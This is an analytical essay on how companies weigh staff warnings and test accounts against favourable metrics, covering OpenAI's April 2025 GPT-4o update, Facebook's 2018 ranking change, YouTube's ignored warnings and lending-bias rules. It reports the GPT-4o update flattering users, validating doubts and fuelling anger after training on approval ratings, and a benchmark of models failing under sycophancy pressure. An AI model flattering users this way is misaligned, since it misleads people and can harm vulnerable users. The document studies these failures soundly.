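Group comparisons can still give early warning. Facebook could have run the researchers' experiment itself at any time, at trivial cost, and a lender can calculate approval ratios before it launches a model. Relman Colfax says that certain financial companies have tested their models for discrimination for years. If such a test leads a lender to fix a model before anyone outside notices, there is usually no leak, lawsuit or report, so the public record probably understates how often internal audits work.

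### The rules in late 2026

US regulators now put less pressure on lenders to run these tests. In 2024 the priorities of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) still included automated decisions about credit cards, according to Orrick's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026). But the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*, released in December 2025, says that the bureau's work has since "shifted significantly" to match the current administration's priorities. One of the executive orders it cites, number 14281, tells federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the search for less discriminatory models. The bureau has also moved to drop disparate impact from its main rule on lending discrimination. States can still act under their own laws, and a later administration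 could question a lender that stops testing about its conduct in these years.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the data for bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. Most US lenders outside the mortgage market cannot legally ask applicants their race, so those that want to check their own models must first guess it from surnames and addresses.

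## Staff judgement and test accounts against good numbers

Every audit, survey and sample described so far began with someone deciding what to count. Employees sometimes notice a harm before anyone can measure it, because they use the product themselves or talk to people who depend on it. If the test results look good but employees are worried, managers have to decide whether to trust the results or the employees. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025, before updating GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT.

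### A ChatGPT update that "felt" slightly off

To shape a model's behaviour, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check.

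A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is the weight that approval gets in training, then

honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w

flattering answer = 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

When approval has 15% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.77 and the flattering answer scores 0.73. At 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.76 and the honest answer 0.74. Two changes that each add 15 points of weight to approval would therefore look fine when tested separately, but training with both would favour flattery.

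Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, checked it for safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The scores were generally good and the users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company went ahead with the launch because users had reacted well.

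Those reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. The company had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so the model would probably have done well in the test whether its answers had become more useful or only more flattering.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

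OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised that it could in future block a launch over a model's behaviour on the basis of qualitative signals alone, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the vibe checks (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account).

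### What employees later told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the episode. It reports that the A/B test compared several candidate versions. Users preferred one that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Retention, which exposes many bad proxies, therefore also favoured the flattering model.

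The employees' account also differs from OpenAI's on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The team thought the model was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. If the employees are right, the objection was specific enough to test. A few hundred prompts presenting bad ideas would have shown whether HH praised such ideas more often than the old model did. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

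In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had already received a wave of e-mails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. GG, the version that OpenAI restored in April, dated from late March, and Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. It adjusted the system prompt but did not replace GG as ChatGPT's default model until August.

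The testers' warning about HH counts as "seen and overruled". OpenAI withdrew HH only three days after the full launch, but did so because users complained. OpenAI also knew that GG had a milder version of the problem and left it mostly unfixed for months.

The harm is much harder to date than the decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be blamed on HH, which was live for about four days. A California teenager who died in April, and whose parents filed a wrongful-death lawsuit in August 2025, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before HH existed. OpenAI could not have seen how common such conversations were, because it was searching for fraud and foreign influence operations and not yet for signs of distress.

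### Measuring flattery after the rollback

For GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test messages and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. However, a model can learn to score well without becoming more honest, much as GPT-4o had learned to satisfy users.

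A measurement on real traffic is more convincing. In early A/B tests, OpenAI took random samples of ChatGPT's responses and found that sycophancy fell by 69% in responses to free users and 75% in responses to paying users. The company didn't publish the underlying levels, so the 75% fall could be from 8% of responses to 2%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it friendlier. In the announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on its developer forum, the company reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This time, therefore, it had used its new measure to check the kind of change that had gone wrong in April.

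OpenAI also began to measure distress. After GPT-5's release, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Many people with these conditions would use a popular chatbot anyway, so the figures don't show how many ChatGPT had harmed. They also don't show whether GPT-5 was an improvement, because there is no comparable sample from the spring. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an update on October 3 reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards for such conversations by 65 to 80%. The addendum also introduced a test for emotional reliance.

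That same month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A growth target with a deadline makes it harder to delay an update that users like, though OpenAI can pursue growth and still keep its promise to respect testers' doubts.

In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated before release how often the model would produce disallowed content on a realistic sample of user traffic. That estimate is a better guide to everyday use than results on unusually hard questions. But most flattery doesn't break any content policy, so it needs a separate measure.

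An outside benchmark, *FIGS* (2026), tested eight recent models in 390 conversations designed to tempt them into sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of them. Because the conversations are deliberately difficult, this figure doesn't show how often the model is sycophantic in ordinary use. Across the eight models, 94% of the cited failures came after the first reply, so a test of single answers would miss nearly all of them.

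When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its failure rate fell to 3.1%. But in another 110 conversations, where the user deserved reassurance or agreement, the same instruction raised its failures from 1 to 17. A company that measures only flattery could therefore swap a model that agrees with everyone for one that withholds support from people who need it, so OpenAI needs guardrails against both failures.

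Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects. Eight states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to increase engagement and build dependency. No court has yet tested that claim. OpenAI says it made a mistake in combining reward signals, but the employees' report that return visits helped HH win will be useful to the states.

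### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and family. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying people would spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that give another reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

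Facebook measured success in points, giving one for a like, five for a reaction such as an angry face, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Without the multipliers, a political post with ten likes and 20 long, furious comments would earn 610 points, while a holiday photo with 300 likes would earn 300.

The numbers Facebook watched most closely were encouraging. In tests in August 2018, time on the service fell, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. As described earlier, top satisfaction rose by 0.5% and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. Cunningham and colleagues add that other measures, such as whether people found their feed relevant, changed little or not at all. A Facebook document from 2020 called measures of users' sentiment "often too noisy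 to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

During the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen. Hagey and Horwitz give no figures and mention no comparison group, so users may have been unhappy for other reasons. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a business interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

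In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told the company. One party in Poland estimated that negative posts had risen from half to 80% of its output, and it blamed the ranking change. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

The holdout group could not have revealed the parties' shift to angrier posts, because its members followed the same parties and saw those posts too. Facebook learned about the shift by asking the people who wrote the posts. Their accounts are imperfect evidence, because a party would rather blame an algorithm than its own staff. But a party gains little by admitting that its posts have become more negative, and parties in several countries made the same complaint.

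Staff also proposed remedies. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting the spread of posts that reach people who don't follow or know the original author. The team later focused on a part of the formula that boosted posts predicted to get comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening it for political and health content reduced the spread of false posts, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

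Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other content. Stepanov wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI means meaningful social interactions). In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later statement that Facebook had removed all the extra weight those predictions gave such posts.

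The main change to political ranking came roughly three years after the first worrying surveys and 28 months after the report on European parties. For ordinary content, and for political content until 2020, the case belongs under "seen and overruled". There is no lead time to measure, because no lagging metric moved in a way that anyone can tie to the new ranking. Facebook's revenue reached $86 billion in 2020. One security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages had increased by 43%, but it began counting after clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the new ranking started.

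Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, told the reporters that any optimization gets exploited in some ways, and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage. He said Facebook made the 2021 change because the downsides of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. A spokesperson quoted in FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and said some of them had been growing for decades. That is true, but staff had made a narrower claim in the memos, that the ranking rewarded anger and sensationalism. Facebook's documents also record a benefit, since people found posts from close friends more meaningful and trustworthy.

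### Test accounts: "Carol Smith" and a new user in Kerala

An employee can check what a system recommends by opening a new account and looking at the feed. This needs no survey, complaint or large sample, and it shows the whole feed one person would see. A reviewer who labels posts one at a time might approve each of them without noticing that nearly all the posts in the feed are of the same kind.

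On February 4, 2019, a Facebook researcher created an account for an imaginary person in the Indian state of Kerala. For three weeks the account followed every recommendation to join groups, watch videos or visit pages, according to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*. Saaliq and Pathi (2021), in *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India*, report that harmless-looking groups filled up with false rumours, anti-Muslim posts and gore. The researcher wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in those three weeks than in their entire life.

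During the test, a militant attack in Kashmir killed over 40 Indian soldiers and brought India close to war with Pakistan. The researcher acknowledged that the weeks weren't typical but argued that the test showed how such content could dominate in a crisis. Facebook says the study led to deeper analysis and contributed to changes in its recommendations. It doesn't say what changed or when, so we can't confirm that it acted in time.

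An internal report from July 2019, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", describes another imaginary user, "Carol Smith". QAnon is a conspiracy theory. The researcher running the account engaged with whatever Facebook suggested. CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* reports that after a few days the account saw only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content. The news site The Markup reports that Facebook first recommended conspiracy theories to the account within two days. It also quotes Frederic Filloux, a media critic who warned in 2018 that giving more weight to groups "could backfire terribly".

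One test account can prove that a path to bad content exists, but not how many people take it, because few real users accept every suggestion. The result is still some evidence about frequency. If only one new account in 100 would end up like Carol's, a researcher who tried once would have a 1% chance of finding such an account. A researcher who tried 20 accounts and wrote about the worst would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20). A test account is therefore much stronger evidence when its creator writes down the rules beforehand and reports every attempt.

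Facebook could easily have found out how common Carol's experience was. It knew which groups it recommended to every real newcomer, so it could have counted how many got recommendations like hers and how many joined those groups. Academics don't have such records, so they need more test accounts. UC Davis describes an audit of YouTube that used 100,000 automated "sock puppets". YouTube's recommendations mostly matched an account's politics, and those for right-leaning accounts often came from channels that promoted extremism or conspiracy theories. Using so many accounts keeps chance from distorting the results, but programs don't choose videos as people do, so real viewers may get different recommendations.

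### The warnings at YouTube

In 2012 YouTube began pursuing a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in October 2016. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that YouTube's leaders had been too focused on engagement to act on staff warnings about extreme and misleading videos. The full article, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, draws on accounts from more than 20 people who worked at YouTube or had recently left.

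The most specific warning came from Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016. Before leaving, he proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. He argued that people with bad intentions learn what the rules allow and stay just within them. The head of YouTube policy received the proposal and YouTube turned it down, so the case belongs under "seen and overruled". In January 2019, more than two years after the proposal, YouTube introduced essentially the same rule for what it called borderline content.

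Other warnings were less formal. Three days after the US election of November 2016, a YouTube employee told a staff meeting that outlets known for outrage dominated the most-watched election videos. The point was widely discussed, but YouTube made no immediate change. In early 2018 another employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. Someone familiar with the executive team did not recall them seeing this analysis, so it is best described as "recorded but unread".

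After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, a video claiming the victims were actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources. Managers refused, and Bloomberg's source didn't know why. The managers could have had a good reason, since the rule would also have excluded accurate reports from small or new channels.

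A YouTube spokeswoman disputed that the company put engagement above everything else or that its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, was inattentive. She said YouTube had used a measure called "responsibility" in its recommendations since 2017, drawing on millions of survey answers a week, and had made more than 30 policy updates in 2018. She also said extreme content generally doesn't perform well on YouTube. That seems to conflict with the alt-right category, but the company published no figures that would settle the question.

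This evidence is weaker than Facebook's memos because much of it rests on the memories of anonymous sources, some of whom left in frustration. Legal advice may also have made written evidence scarce. A former executive said that lawyers verbally advised employees outside moderation not to look for questionable videos, since knowing about them could weaken YouTube's legal position. Staff who followed that advice would have had fewer warnings to give.

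In one case a leader stopped a project before launch, partly on judgement. YouTube's staff had worked for at least a year on a plan to pay creators according to how much people watched, including for videos without ads. Wojcicki presented it to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in October 2017. Two people familiar with the exchange said Pichai rejected the plan in part because he feared it would feed people more of what they already believed. Another said Google was worried about making payments too complicated. If the first account is right, Pichai acted without any data showing harm, though we can't know whether the plan would have caused any.

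### Specific warnings, and who could stop a launch

Zunger and Stepanov both named the content that worried them and proposed a change to the ranking, and Stepanov's team even had test results. Neither persuaded the person who had to approve the change. By OpenAI's account, its testers gave a vaguer warning, but the company withdrew the model within days. A precise warning is easier to check, but these cases give no reason to think that precision alone persuades decision-makers. OpenAI could restore the previous model, and hundreds of millions of users had seen the fault. Facebook would have had to give up some of the engagement that the 2018 change was designed to recover.

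None of these employees could stop anything on their own. Meta's "Scammiest Scammer" report named the worst advertisers, but its writer apparently couldn't close their accounts. Béjar's 2021 e-mail about teenagers reached Zuckerberg with figures and a proposal, and that wasn't enough either. A company that wants staff judgement to work as a safeguard could let a small group delay a launch for a fixed time, such as two weeks, while somebody tests the objection. Executives would keep the final decision, and a mistaken objection would delay the project by two weeks instead of ending it.

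### Weighing a vague objection against a good test

People in large companies object to changes all the time, often because they preferred the old version or worked on it. Mistaken objections, like other false alarms, leave little public record, and no company has published how often employees' objections turn out to be wrong. These stories therefore don't show that companies should always listen to worried employees.

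That unknown rate determines how strongly an objection suggests harm. Suppose five of every 100 updates do harm that the usual tests miss, and testers object to four of those five and to a fifth of the harmless updates.

| | Testers object | Testers don't object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless updates | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

An objection raises the chance of harm from 5% to about 17%, so more than four out of five objections are wrong. Delaying all 23 updates is still worthwhile if a harmful launch does more than about six times as much damage as a delay, and if the delay is long enough to find the fault. If the testers instead object to 60% of harmless updates, an objection raises the chance of harm to only 6.6%, and managers would have good reason to ignore it.

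A positive A/B test should reduce worry about an objection only if the result would have been worse had the objection been right. For example, if testers complain that a new model is slow, but users in the test get their answers as fast as before, the objection is much weaker. Higher user approval doesn't similarly weaken a complaint that the model flatters people, because approval would be expected to rise whether or not the complaint was right. OpenAI weighed the test against the testers' concern as if good results could offset it, but the test provided almost no evidence about that concern.

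The best response to a vague objection is often to ask what the person noticed and build a quick test for it. OpenAI did something like this when people worried about ChatGPT's humanlike voice, introduced in 2024. Outside testers had told ChatGPT "I'll miss you" when their work ended. The company and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Voice made no difference, so that worry seems unfounded. But the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more.

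Companies could also find out whose judgement to trust. Before each launch, testers would write down which behaviour worries them and how likely they think it is to cause trouble, and someone would check six months later whether it did. The check should cover both updates launched despite objections and updates nobody objected to, so that the company can compare how often each kind caused trouble. After 50 or 100 launches, a company would know whether "it feels off" from its own testers justifies a two-week delay.
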